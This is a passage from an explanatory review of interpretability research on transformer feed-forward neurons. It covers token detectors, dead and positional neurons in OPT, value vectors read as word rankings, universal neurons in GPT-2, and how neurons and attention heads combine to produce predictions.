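The paper's appendix gives less detailed results for longer sequences. For bigrams, Voita and colleagues report only how many different bigrams account for 95% of a neuron's activations, a number that is lower for larger models. For trigrams, they repeated the detector test but allowed up to 50 trigrams per neuron instead of five tokens. Larger models again have more detectors, each layer covers mostly new trigrams, and the number of covered trigrams jumps at 30 billion parameters.

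A neuron can pass the trigram test without detecting trigrams, because most trigrams are rare. If a trigram appears only once in the text and the neuron is active on it, the neuron is active on 100% of that trigram's appearances. Suppose a neuron detects a single rare word that appears 40 times, each time after a different pair of words. The neuron is active on 40 trigrams that each appear once, so it passes the test even though the first two words don't affect it. The paper mentions no minimum count that would rule this out. Neurons in larger models are also active less often, which by itself would let more of them pass.

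The number of trigram detectors is best read as an upper limit on the number of neurons that depend on all three words. A better test would change the earlier words, keep the last one and check whether the neuron still activates. Both tests miss any sequence that a model represents with several neurons in superposition, as researchers have found for some compound words.

### Suppressing the current token

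Voita and colleagues then applied vocabulary projection to the detectors' value vectors. Three of their examples from the 66B model are below, without variants that differ only in capitalization or spacing.

| Layer | Neuron | Active on | Words it raises most | Words it lowers most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13416 | title, titles | holder, holders, shot | title, titles |
| 5 | 34220 | weather | patterns, conditions, pattern | antry, bart, weather |
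| 10 | 23921 | school, schools, schooling | girl, boy, house, district | school, schools |

The raised words are what the key-value account predicts, since they complete common bigrams ("weather patterns", "school district", "title holder") or single words ("schoolgirl", "schoolboy"). A neuron of this kind closely resembles a stored bigram.

Voita and colleagues ranked tokens by how much a neuron raises or lowers their scores. Surprisingly, the token that activates the neuron was often at the bottom of the list. Earlier studies had examined only the top. For over 80% of token-detecting neurons, the value vector points away from the tokens the neuron detects.

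One plausible reason is that the residual stream starts as the vector of the current token. OPT and GPT-2 use the same word vectors for input and output, so the current token initially tends to get a high score as the next token. Suppose "weather" has the vector (1, 0) and "patterns" has (0, 1). At the token "weather", the stream starts as (1, 0), which gives "weather" a score of 1 and "patterns" a score of 0. A neuron with key (1, 0) and value (0, 0.9) would change the stream to (1, 0.9), and "weather" would still have the higher score. If the value were (−0.8, 0.9) instead, the stream would become (0.2, 0.9), and "patterns" would have the higher score.

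Voita and colleagues argue that the model explicitly removes information about the current token from the residual stream, whereas the usual view before their work was that later additions obscured it. They believe this is the first example of a mechanism specialised for removing information from the stream.

A vector unrelated to the detected token would point away from it about half the time, so 80% is well above chance. However, Voita and colleagues give no figure for tokens that a neuron does *not* detect, and they did not ablate the detectors to see whether the model starts repeating words. Vocabulary projection is probably more reliable here than it usually is in early layers, because the early residual stream still contains much of the current token's own vector, so a value vector that points the opposite way cancels part of it.

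The "weather" neuron lowers the word's score as a prediction, but this may be closer to recoding the word than to "removing information" about it. The neuron adds the same direction to the residual stream whenever the token is "weather", and almost never otherwise, so a later layer could identify the word from that direction alone.

A study of a different model, Llama-2-7b, gives some support to this distinction. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear classifiers to identify the current token from the residual stream at each layer. Accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token name or word, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. So Llama seems to lose a token's identity mainly where the token forms part of a larger unit. The study did not trace the loss to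 particular neurons.

### Dead neurons

Many OPT neurons were never active. Voita and colleagues checked this on a larger sample of over 20 million tokens, which added legal opinions, medical abstracts, European Parliament proceedings and other sources. In some layers of the 66B model, over 70% of the neurons stayed at zero throughout. These "dead" neurons are all in the first half of the network. Larger models have more dead neurons, and their other neurons are active less often.

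Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers represent simple patterns, such as particular words, and that these are few enough for a large model to have dedicated neurons for some of them and still have neurons left over. They suggest that later layers have none left over because they represent a much larger range of meanings.

But a neuron can look dead and still have a use. A neuron that is active on one token in seven million has about a 6% chance of staying at zero for 20 million tokens. OPT's training text had 180 billion tokens, so such a neuron would have been active over 25,000 times during training. A neuron that responds to an obscure name, or to a passage that appeared a few hundred times in the training text, would almost certainly look dead in this sample.

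Voita and colleagues accept this possibility and say it would further support the idea of dedicated neurons. Dead neurons are therefore weak evidence for the idea, because it is consistent with them whether they are spare or specialised. Training could also explain dead neurons. Once it has made a ReLU neuron inactive on every token, the neuron receives no gradient and tends to stay inactive.

### Positional neurons

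Some neurons were active only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. This led Voita and colleagues to look for neurons that depend on position. They used texts of exactly 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, maths problems and code, and computed the mutual information between a neuron's being active and the position:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[r_p \log\frac{r_p}{r} + (1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right]$$

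Here *T* is 2,048, $r_p$ is how often the neuron is active at position *p*, and *r* is how often it is active overall. If position makes no difference, every $r_p$ equals *r* and the result is zero. A neuron that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second scores log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if it scored above 0.05, a fairly low threshold. A neuron active on two thirds of the tokens in the first half and one third of those in the second scores 0.057, even though its activation could depend mostly on something other than position. They therefore separated strong patterns, in which a neuron is always or never active over some range of positions, from weaker ones.

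In the second layer of the 125M model, ten strongly positional neurons switch on and off at regular intervals. Their ranges are shifted copies of each other, and all ten are needed to cover every position. Oscillating neurons are common in models smaller than 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models have none and rely on coarser patterns. When Voita and colleagues trained a 125M model without position vectors, it still developed positional neurons, but none that oscillated.

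Voita and colleagues see positional neurons as a problem for the key-value account, in which each key captures a pattern in text and each value represents the words that follow. A strongly positional neuron has the same activation pattern on Wikipedia and on computer code, so its key doesn't capture anything about the text. Its value vector doesn't seem to favour any meaningful set of words either.

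Positional neurons still fit the account's arithmetic, because the stream contains information about position, the neuron's key matches it, and the layer adds the value vector in response. But any neuron would fit in this sense, so defending the account this way gives up the part that experiments can test. A better defense is that most of the strongest patterns are in early layers, where a meaningless word list from the value vector is weak evidence about what a neuron does. The neuron could, for example, help later ones that respond to a word only near the start of a text. Positional neurons would then be part of how the model detects patterns, rather than stored patterns themselves.

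A defender of the account can also point out that it still holds for most neurons despite a few exceptions, and Voita and colleagues agree that it fits some of their token detectors. But the original account covers "each" neuron, so even a few exceptions contradict it. It is also unclear whether the WikiText-103 experiment would have revealed positional neurons, since the students looked only for patterns in the text itself.

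### What carries over to GPT-2 and BERT

In the published version of the paper, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) warn that the results may not hold for models with other activation functions. In GPT-2 and BERT, which use GELU, a neuron with a slightly negative activation still has an effect. A GELU version of the "weather" neuron could subtract a little of its value vector at almost every word except "weather", making "weather" slightly more likely and "patterns" slightly less likely throughout the text. A GPT-2 neuron would therefore count as dead only if its output were always negligible, which again requires a threshold. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) applies this approach to LLaMA-2, judging neurons by the size of the vector they add.

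The closest thing to a replication in GPT-2 is *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024). They studied five retrained copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The copies of each size differed only in their random starting weights. They looked for neurons whose activations over 100 million tokens closely matched those of some neuron in the other copies. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons met their threshold. The most common kind activates almost only when the current token is a particular word or part of a word, and is found mostly in the first two layers.

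Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the variance in a neuron's activations a given token explains, instead of using the 95% test. Their measure does not require deciding what counts as active. If a neuron has an activation of about 4 on a word that makes up 1% of the text and about −0.1 elsewhere, give or take 0.05, the word explains over 98% of the variance. But large activations dominate this measure, so a neuron can score well and still be weakly active on many other words. The GPT-2 neurons may therefore be less exclusive than OPT's detectors.

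Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that respond to the *previous* token, including one that is active when that token contains a comma. For positional neurons, they followed the procedure used for OPT and got similar results, mostly in the first three layers.

The evidence on suppression is less clear. OPT's detectors are in the first half of the network and lower the score of the current word. Voita and colleagues (2024) cite Gurnee and colleagues as having validated this finding too, but the suppression neurons in GPT-2 differ. They are in the last layers and lower the scores of words that might come next, such as years between 1700 and 2050. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that suppression neurons are densest in the final layers of every model it covers.

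In GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found early neurons whose key and value vectors point in nearly opposite directions, so that they subtract what they detect. However, these neurons are active very often, unlike a detector of one particular word. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared input and output weights in 12 models with gated layers, including versions of Llama, Gemma and OLMo. Neurons in the early-middle layers tend to add more of what they detect, while neurons that subtract it are mostly in the last few layers. They conclude that the findings from OPT and GPT-2 may not generalise to gated models.

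*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that each layer partly reverses what the previous one added in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma but not GPT-2. This doesn't rule out token suppression in GPT-2, because a neuron could cancel part of the original word vector without reversing what the previous layer added.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) provides causal evidence that GPT-2's early feed-forward weights matter for bigrams. Chang and Bergen searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for a small set of weights that predicts the next token from the current one alone when all other weights except the word vectors and normalisation are set to zero. They found such sets in every model, with the largest share of the weights in the first feed-forward layer. In GPT-2 large, the set they studied contained 0.10% of the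 weights outside the word vectors. Removing the bigram weights from a full model severely damaged its predictions, while removing the same number of random weights had almost no effect.

Chang and Bergen also found that the first layer already turns the residual stream sharply towards the next token, much earlier than the spread of detectors over OPT's layers suggests. Both findings could hold if the first layer makes a rough bigram prediction and later detectors refine it for particular words. But Chang and Bergen's search selected individual weights rather than whole neurons, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 has a neuron for "weather patterns". The selected weights were concentrated in the first layer even in untrained models, so this concentration partly reflects the architecture or the search method.

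The 350M OPT model is a reason not to assume that BERT has clean token detectors. It has positional neurons but no dead neurons, and its activations are not concentrated on a few tokens as they are in the other sizes. Voita and colleagues point out that it normalises the residual stream after each attention and feed-forward layer, while the other OPT models normalise the input beforehand. BERT normalises afterwards too, while GPT-2 does the same as the other OPT models. One model is not enough to show that this difference is the cause.

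Suppressing the current token is also less useful in BERT. At a masked position, that token is only the mask symbol, and when the training procedure selects a word but leaves it unchanged, the current token is the correct prediction.

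## What an active neuron adds to the prediction

The "weather" neuron in OPT raises the score of "patterns", as the key-value account predicts, but we can't infer from a few clear examples what most value vectors do. Geva and colleagues tested their conjecture about value vectors in 2020 and found support for it in only a small share of neurons, all in the upper layers. Later work on GPT-2 found that many value vectors promote a group of related words, and that some important neurons promote no words.

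### A value vector as a ranking of words

If $e_w$ is the output vector of word *w*, a value vector $v_i$ gives the word a score of $e_w \cdot v_i$. A neuron with activation $a_i$ adds $a_i$ times this score to the word's existing score, $e_w \cdot x$. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write this as

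$$p(w \mid x + a_i v_i) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(a_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$$

The product $a_i v_i$ is called a sub-update. Each word $w$ has its own score $e_w \cdot v_i$, which is the same for every text. The text changes only the activation $a_i$, which multiplies every word's score by the same amount.

In the toy model, neuron A's value vector gives "York", "Delhi" and "the" scores of 1, 0 and −1. With an activation of 2, these become 2, 0 and −2, so the neuron multiplies the odds of "York" against "Delhi" by $e^2$, or about 7.4. With an activation of 0.5, it multiplies them by only about 1.6. "York" gets the highest score from the neuron in both cases because both activations are positive.

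A negative activation reverses the order. If GELU gives neuron A an activation of −0.1, the scores become −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and "the" now ranks highest. Negative GELU activations are always small, but Geva and colleagues found that neurons with negative activations were sometimes among the ten largest contributors to a GPT-2 layer's output. They measured contribution as the size of the activation multiplied by the length of the value vector. They suggest that being able to reverse a ranking helps explain why GELU works well in transformers, but they did not test this.

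A neuron can also raise a word's score without raising its probability, because the probability depends on the other words' scores too. If two words each have a probability of one half, and a neuron adds 2 to the first word's score and 1 to the second's, the second word's probability falls to 0.27.

### Comparing the top word with the next word

For every neuron in the WikiText-103 model, Geva and colleagues compared the top-ranked word from the neuron's value vector with the word that followed the neuron's top trigger example. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose quickly, reaching 3.5%, or about 143 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. A word drawn at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would match 0.0004% of the time.

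Random draws are a weak comparison, though, because some words are far more common than others. "The" makes up about one word in twenty of English text, so a value vector with "the" at the top would match the next word after about 5% of random prefixes. A fairer comparison would pair each neuron's top word with the trigger example of another neuron in the same layer. If value vectors in the upper layers rank common words higher, part of the rise to 3.5% is unrelated to their keys.

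However, a meaningful value vector could easily fail this test, which counts only one word after one text. A value vector that ranks "York" first and "Delhi" second fails if the text is about New Delhi. Geva and colleagues therefore also checked where the actual next word ranked, and found that it tended to rank higher in the upper layers. The 3.5% is good evidence that some neurons pair a context with its continuation, but it is a poor estimate of how many do, and it gives no reason to think that the other 96.5% do so too.

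Matches were more common among the value vectors that most strongly favour their top word. The researchers took the 100 value vectors that gave their top word the highest probability, 97 of them in layers 11 to 16. They compared each top word with the words that followed the neuron's 50 top trigger examples. At least one example matched for 46 of the 100, and the researchers published six of these.

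| Layer | Neuron | Top word | Matches out of 50 | End of one matching text, before the top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 881 | part | 46 | owing in large |
| 16 | 2070 | line | 42 | one ship of the |
| 15 | 222 | each | 34 | when bees and wasps resemble |
| 16 | 752 | played | 8 | girlfriend of a depressed man ( |
| 13 | 2601 | extratropical | 2 | large scale storms such as |
| 12 | 3186 | jail | 2 | sentenced to twenty days in |

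"In large part" and "ship of the line" look very much like stored word sequences. "Jail" has only two matches, but these are unlikely to be accidental. If one word in 100,000 is "jail", the chance that it follows at least one of 50 unrelated texts is 0.05%. For a word that makes up 1% of the text, the chance is 39%, so one match would mean little. But 54 of the 100 value vectors had no match, although the researchers had picked the ones most likely to match.

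The experiment compares weights with training text without altering any neuron, so it can't show that neuron 881 causes the model to predict "part" after "in large".

### Value vectors that favour a group of words

A value vector might favour a group of related words, such as words for food, even when its top word is not the one that comes next. In 2022, Geva and colleagues looked for such groups in the WikiText-103 model and in GPT-2 small, taking ten random value vectors from each layer. Graduate students read the top 30 words for each vector and looked for concepts shared by at least four of the words. One GPT-2 value vector favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another favoured "which", "whose", "whom" and "wherein".

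The students did the same for ten random vectors, whose coordinates had the same mean and spread as those of the real value vectors, and for complete feed-forward layer outputs. The table gives the share of top words that belonged to a concept. The figures for value vectors and layer outputs exclude concepts made up of function words or punctuation.

| Source of the word list | WikiText-103 model | GPT-2 small |
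|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Complete layer outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

These are shares of words, not of neurons. In GPT-2, an average of 11 of the 30 top words belonged to a concept. The share ranged from 20% to 65% depending on the layer.

The value vectors did more than twice as well as the random vectors. Individual coordinates of BERT's residual stream failed this kind of comparison in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues. The gap in GPT-2 is even larger for concepts based on meaning, at 24.9% against 4%. But the comparison used only ten random vectors, and they don't reproduce how the coordinates of real value vectors vary together. Random mixtures of real value vectors would have been a harder test.

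Geva and colleagues think the students missed some concepts because they saw the words without context. The one fully annotated list they published, from the WikiText-103 model, supports this. It consists mostly of words for position, such as "front", "rear" and "upstream". The student left out "hind", perhaps because the description provided with it said it was a fish. But the student also made the opposite error, recording a second concept, "naming", that covers only three words, one fewer than the rules required.

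The students found concepts in every layer, including those where the 2020 experiment found almost no matches. The two results are compatible because a neuron in layer 3 may add a direction that represents food, which later layers use to identify the text's topic, without making "sushi" a likely next word. A coherent word list is therefore weaker evidence of an early neuron's effect on the prediction than it seems.

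### Promoting words and eliminating them

A word can become the model's top candidate because neurons raise its score or because they lower the scores of other words. Geva and colleagues tried to distinguish these two causes using 2,000 sentences, the WikiText-103 model and a 24-layer GPT-2. They applied vocabulary projection to the residual stream before and after each feed-forward layer, looking for saturation events, in which the model's final prediction moves into first place and stays there, and elimination events, in which the top word drops out of first place. For each sentence, they took the largest such drop.

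For each event, they recorded the scores that the word received from the layer's ten largest sub-updates, averaged over all events.

| Model | Event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | Elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiText-103 model | Saturation | 1.2 | under 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiText-103 model | Elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

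The eliminated words are more informative than the promoted ones, because the researchers selected saturation events in which a word had moved up, so high scores are expected there. If neurons pushed a word out of first place, its scores should be negative, but its mean score is close to zero. The researchers conclude that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting words, so that one word loses first place when another overtakes it.

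The evidence for this is incomplete. The ten largest sub-updates typically make up only about 5% of the total size of a layer's sub-updates, and thousands of small negative scores could add up. A word's score also matters only relative to other words' scores, and the table doesn't include the word that took over first place.

The pattern also does not hold near the output. In the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of the WikiText-103 model, some of the largest sub-updates strongly lower the top candidate's score. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to small groups of similar value vectors, which make up 1.7% of all value vectors in GPT-2 and 1.1% in the WikiText-103 model. Some of these are in the upper layers and favour very rare words, while others are spread over all layers and favour common ones. They are mostly active when the text is at most three tokens long or the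 next word is easy to guess, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

### Reading keys as words

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended vocabulary projection to key vectors, mostly in GPT-2 medium, the 24-layer version. If *E* is the matrix of output word vectors and *E′* is a matrix that undoes it, the dot product of the stream with a key can be rewritten as

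$$x\,k^\top = (xE)(E'k^\top), \qquad EE' = I$$

The first bracket contains the stream's score for every word, and the second contains the key's weight for every word. We can then read a key as the list of words with the largest weights.

Several matrices satisfy this condition. The standard choice, the pseudo-inverse, puts too little of the information at the top of the list, which is the only part people read. Dar and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 1,000 largest entries in each bracket. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match with the true dot products, the pseudo-inverse scored 0.10 and the transpose of *E* scored 0.83. They therefore used the transpose, which is only an approximate inverse but treats keys in the same way as value vectors.

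For about 5% of GPT-2 medium's neurons, the key's top 100 words and the value's top 100 words overlap by at least 15%. Two random lists of 100 words from GPT-2's vocabulary would share 0.2 words on average. One of these neurons has months in both lists, another has sports, and another has words about thinking and memory. A neuron in layer 3 (counting from 0) has "purposes", "sake", "reasons", "ages", "convenience" and "foreseeable", many of which often follow "for".

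Although the last example looks like a set of stored phrases, the neuron's key resembles "sake". If the neuron detected "for" and then raised "sake", we would expect its key to resemble "for". The neuron may instead become active once the stream already points towards "sake", and then strengthen that prediction. Vocabulary projection can't confirm this, because GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input words and predictions. A key that resembles "July" could respond to "July" as the current word or as a likely next one.

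Dar and colleagues warn that their method requires a prediction head without a non-linearity, which rules out BERT in theory. They still tried it on two BERT models trained from different random starting weights. They projected both models' weights onto the vocabulary and matched the layers whose projections correlated most strongly. Each layer tended to match the layer at the same depth in the other model, whereas matching the raw weights produced no pattern. BERT's weights therefore contain information about words that recurs across training runs, but this doesn't make the word list of a single BERT neuron reliable.

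### Neurons that recur across GPT-2 models

A neuron whose role was an accident of training probably wouldn't reappear in a retrained model. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recur across their five copies of GPT-2 medium. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron with the most similar activations in each of the other four and averaged the correlations. Each copy has nearly 100,000 neurons, so some will match well by chance. To correct for this, they subtracted the best correlations they found after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer, and called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

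The 1,253 universal neurons in GPT-2 medium are about 1.3% of that model's neurons, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The rest may still be useful, since a feature could recur as a combination of neurons even if no single neuron matches.

Almost all universal neurons in the later layers have a distinctive effect on the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues identified this effect from the spread of scores over all words.

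- Prediction neurons raise a small set of related words and leave most others nearly unchanged. One raises the years from 1700 to 2050.
- Suppression neurons lower such a set. One lowers tokens that contain an opening bracket.
- Partition neurons divide the whole vocabulary in two. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons outnumber them just before the output. This pattern holds in all five copies of GPT-2 medium and in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Gurnee and colleagues therefore revise the 2022 conclusion about promotion and argue that late feed-forward layers both promote and suppress. Their account fits the strongly negative scores that the 2022 study found in GPT-2's last two layers.

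Some neurons, called prediction neurons, raise the probability that the next word is a year, while suppression neurons lower it. The suppression neurons are more active when the next word is a year than when it isn't. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that both kinds respond when a year is plausible and that together they produce a better estimate. For example, if the prediction neurons alone gave years a probability of 0.9 in contexts where a year follows only 70% of the time, suppression neurons could lower this estimate toward 0.7. A neuron's top trigger examples may therefore be full of words that it makes less likely.

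In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. They used a similar definition of universal neurons but only 5 million tokens of text. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 training steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

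Nandan and colleagues also report that setting all universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others had little effect. Taken literally, this would mean that about 94% of GPT-2 small's feed-forward neurons contribute little to its predictions. That is a surprising claim for a small study and needs replication. Zeroing random sets of neurons of the same two sizes would be a useful check. The largest effect came from universal neurons in the first layer, where a word list is least likely to explain it.

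### Effects that word lists miss

Even in the last layer, a neuron can affect the prediction without favouring any words. Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has one of the longest pairs of key and value vectors in the model, yet the scores it gives to words vary less than those of any other neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found that it acts through the final normalisation step, which divides the stream by its standard deviation. The neuron adds a large vector nearly at right angles to the word vectors, which increases the standard deviation and so shrinks every word's score.

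In the toy model, halving the scores of 2, 1 and −2 lowers the probability of "York" from 0.72 to 0.57 and raises the other two. The ranking stays the same, but the prediction is less certain. The researchers call neuron 945 an entropy neuron because fixing it at higher activations made the model less certain in this way, with little change in the rank of the correct word. They also noticed cases where a higher activation made the model more certain, so the neuron's role in normal use may be more complicated.

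Neurons in earlier layers can also affect the prediction through attention. GPT-2's attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) often put nearly all their weight on the first token of a text. The vector they copy from that token is usually very short, so they then have little effect. In GPT-2 medium, neuron 3594 in layer 4 increases the weight that one head in layer 5 puts on the first token. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the neuron's positive contribution to that head's input, the head's output grew. The neuron's value vector changes where the head attends, which its word list would not show.

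In 2020, Geva and colleagues suggested another reason for the poor results in the lower layers. These layers may represent words in a different set of directions from the output. Translating between the two sets of directions could in principle solve this problem, but it can't help with a neuron that serves to switch off an attention head.

Some corrections deal only with normalisation. Gurnee and colleagues subtract the average from each value vector, because normalisation removes it anyway, and centre the output word vectors, because adding the same amount to every word's score has no effect. They also fold the learned scaling of a normalisation step into the weights that follow it. These steps make scores easier to compare but don't correct for the effects of later layers. They may not change the word lists much. When Geva and colleagues normalised GPT-2's value vectors before projecting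 them, about 24 of the top 30 words stayed the same.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, accounts for differences between layers by learning a separate linear translation for each one. Each translation is trained so that projecting the translated stream gives a prediction close to the model's final one. This should help where an early layer uses different directions. But because the translation learns from correlations, it can associate a direction with "York" when streams pointing that way usually lead to "York", even if another part of the model is responsible for the prediction. A better word list for an early neuron is still a hypothesis about the neuron's effect, which ablation can test.

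## How neurons combine to complete a phrase

Each word list describes a single neuron, but a layer's output is the sum of the outputs of thousands of neurons, so the word with the highest total can be one that no neuron ranks first.

Suppose the text so far is "a flight to New" and two neurons are active, each with an activation of 1. (They are not the neurons of the earlier toy model.)

| | York | Delhi | Jersey |
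|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Neuron A alone would give "York" a probability of 0.71, and neuron B alone would give "Delhi" the same. Together they give "Jersey" 0.58 and the other two words 0.21 each. If the activations are *a* and *b*, the three scores are 3*a*, 3*b* and 2*a* + 2*b*, so "Jersey" scores highest as long as each neuron is less than twice as active as the other. If either neuron is ablated, "Jersey" no longer scores highest. An ablation experiment would therefore show that both neurons support "Jersey", while their word lists suggest "York" and "Delhi".

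### When a layer's top word belongs to no neuron

Geva and colleagues (2020) measured how often something like this happens in the WikiText-103 model, using 4,000 random prefixes from the validation set, which the model did not see in training. A typical prefix activated 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, so each sum had roughly 400 to 2,000 terms. The number of active neurons falls towards layer 10, where the students began to find more topics than recurring words.

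For each prefix, the researchers applied vocabulary projection to a layer's complete output and compared its top word with the top word of every value vector in that layer. In every layer, the output's top word matched none of the value vectors' top words for at least about 68% of the prefixes.

A layer's 4,096 neurons can have at most 4,096 different top words, which is under 2% of the model's vocabulary of about 270,000, so a high rate of mismatches is not surprising in itself. The test also counts as mismatches the cases in which one neuron dominates and the others only change which of its top two words ranks first. The result therefore shows that a layer's prediction is usually not the top word of any of its neurons, but it doesn't show that hundreds of neurons contribute equally.

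In the remaining cases, at least one neuron had the same top word as the layer. The predicted word was a common function word, such as "the" or "of", in 60% of these cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very common patterns, so the layer doesn't need to combine neurons to complete them. The 60% is weak evidence for this, because function words make up a large part of English text and the researchers give no figure for the other prefixes. The 43% is stronger evidence, because only four of the 25 prefixes in a 25-token sentence (16%) have fewer than five tokens.

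The layers also combine, since each feed-forward layer adds its output to a stream in which some words are already more likely than others. Geva and colleagues projected the stream onto the vocabulary at every layer. For about a third of the prefixes, the model's final prediction was already the stream's top word in the bottom few layers, and this share grew quickly from layer 10 onwards. The probability of the final prediction grew in a similar way, so later layers often make an already likely word more likely.

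In the vast majority of cases, the stream's top word stayed the same after a feed-forward layer added its output, even though that output usually had a different top word. When the stream's top word did change, the new one was usually a third word and only rarely the layer's. The toy example also illustrates this change if neuron A's scores stand for the stream's and neuron B's for the layer's. The stream's top word is "York" before the addition, the layer's is "Delhi", and the stream's becomes "Jersey" afterwards.

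Geva and colleagues conjectured that the layer might "veto" the stream's top word by lowering its score so that another candidate wins. The toy example shows that no veto is needed, because "York" loses even though neuron B leaves its score unchanged. In their 2022 experiments, Geva and colleagues also found that layers did little to lower the losing word's score directly, except near the output.

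The researchers read 100 cases in which the last feed-forward layer changed the prediction to a third word. In 66 of them, the new word was unrelated in meaning to the old one, such as "same" in place of "people". In the other 34 it was related, as when "earlier" replaced "later" or "stomach" replaced "gastric". *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of factual recall, reports a similar kind of addition, in which several separate mechanisms together produce the right answer, though each is too weak to do so alone.

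### A single neuron for "an"

Sometimes a single neuron has a large effect on its own. In 2023, Miller and Neo found a neuron in GPT-2 Large that helps the model predict the word "an", and *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) builds on that finding. To choose between "a" and "an", the model needs some information about the word that follows, which it has not produced yet.

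Miller and Neo used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Their prompt described someone picking a pear from a pear tree, and continued "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64%. With "lemon" in place of "apple", it preferred "a". The researchers ran the lemon prompt, replaced one part's activations with those from the apple prompt, and measured how much of the original preference came back:

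$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{patched} - D_{lemon}}{D_{apple} - D_{lemon}}$$

Here *D* is the score of "an" minus the score of "a". A recovery of 1 means the patch restores the whole difference between the two prompts, and 0 means it changes nothing.

Patching the whole feed-forward layer 31 (counting from 0, out of 36 layers) recovered 49% of the difference. Patching only neuron 892 in that layer recovered 50%, so the layer's other neurons had almost no net effect on this prompt. The attention results suggested that information about "apple" reaches the position of "picked" in layer 26.

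The neuron's value vector has a much larger dot product with the vector for "an" than any other neuron's. Its key vector also resembles the vector for "an", which suggests that the neuron partly strengthens a prediction that earlier layers have begun.

One prompt can't show what a neuron does in general, so Miller and Neo also ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. But the model ranked "an" first only about 1,500 times, while the word occurred 12,000 times in the text, so it missed at least 87% of the occurrences. A strong activation is therefore a good sign that the model will predict "an", but a poor way to find where "an" comes next.

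Several other neurons also favour "an", so the model may sometimes predict the word without much help from neuron 892. A neuron that favours "though" was much more loosely related to predictions of that word, partly because it also favours "however".

### Attention heads that supply the phrase

Neo and colleagues studied what activates neurons of this kind. In each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 neurons whose value vectors most strongly favour a single word. They ran 10,000 prompts through the model and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most. They took the dot product of the neuron's key vector with the output of every earlier attention head, which measures how much that head helps activate the neuron.

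Some heads contributed only in particular phrases. One neuron favours "as", and one of the heads that activate it does so after "as early" or "as high", but not after "such" or "so long". Another neuron favours "number". One head activates it in texts about rankings, such as "debuted at number one", and a different head does so for "mobile number" and "passport number".

In this example, the phrase "as early as" is stored in the connection between the head and the neuron, rather than in one neuron, where the key-value account would lead us to look. The neuron represents the last word of many phrases, and the head responds to one family of them. Neither the neuron's word list nor its top trigger examples would reveal the stored phrase on its own.

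But these clear cases are not typical. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head contributes, then use the description to predict whether the head would contribute on new prompts. The average score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, while guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-4 did especially badly on heads that respond to any repeated phrase, because each prompt repeated a different phrase.

Neo and colleagues also ablated the heads. In three sizes of GPT-2, the probability of the neuron's word fell more on prompts where the head had contributed than on prompts where it had not. The difference was statistically significant, but the drops were small compared with the original probabilities. They think the drops may be small because similar heads are active in the same contexts, or because other heads take over when one is missing.

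### Searching for groups of neurons

Feed-forward neurons may compensate for each other's errors. GPT-2 has many prediction and suppression neurons for the same class of words, which Gurnee and colleagues took as evidence for an "ensemble", in which partly independent errors tend to cancel out. If six neurons had independent errors of equal size, the error of their average would be about 41% as large as one neuron's ($1/\sqrt{6}$).

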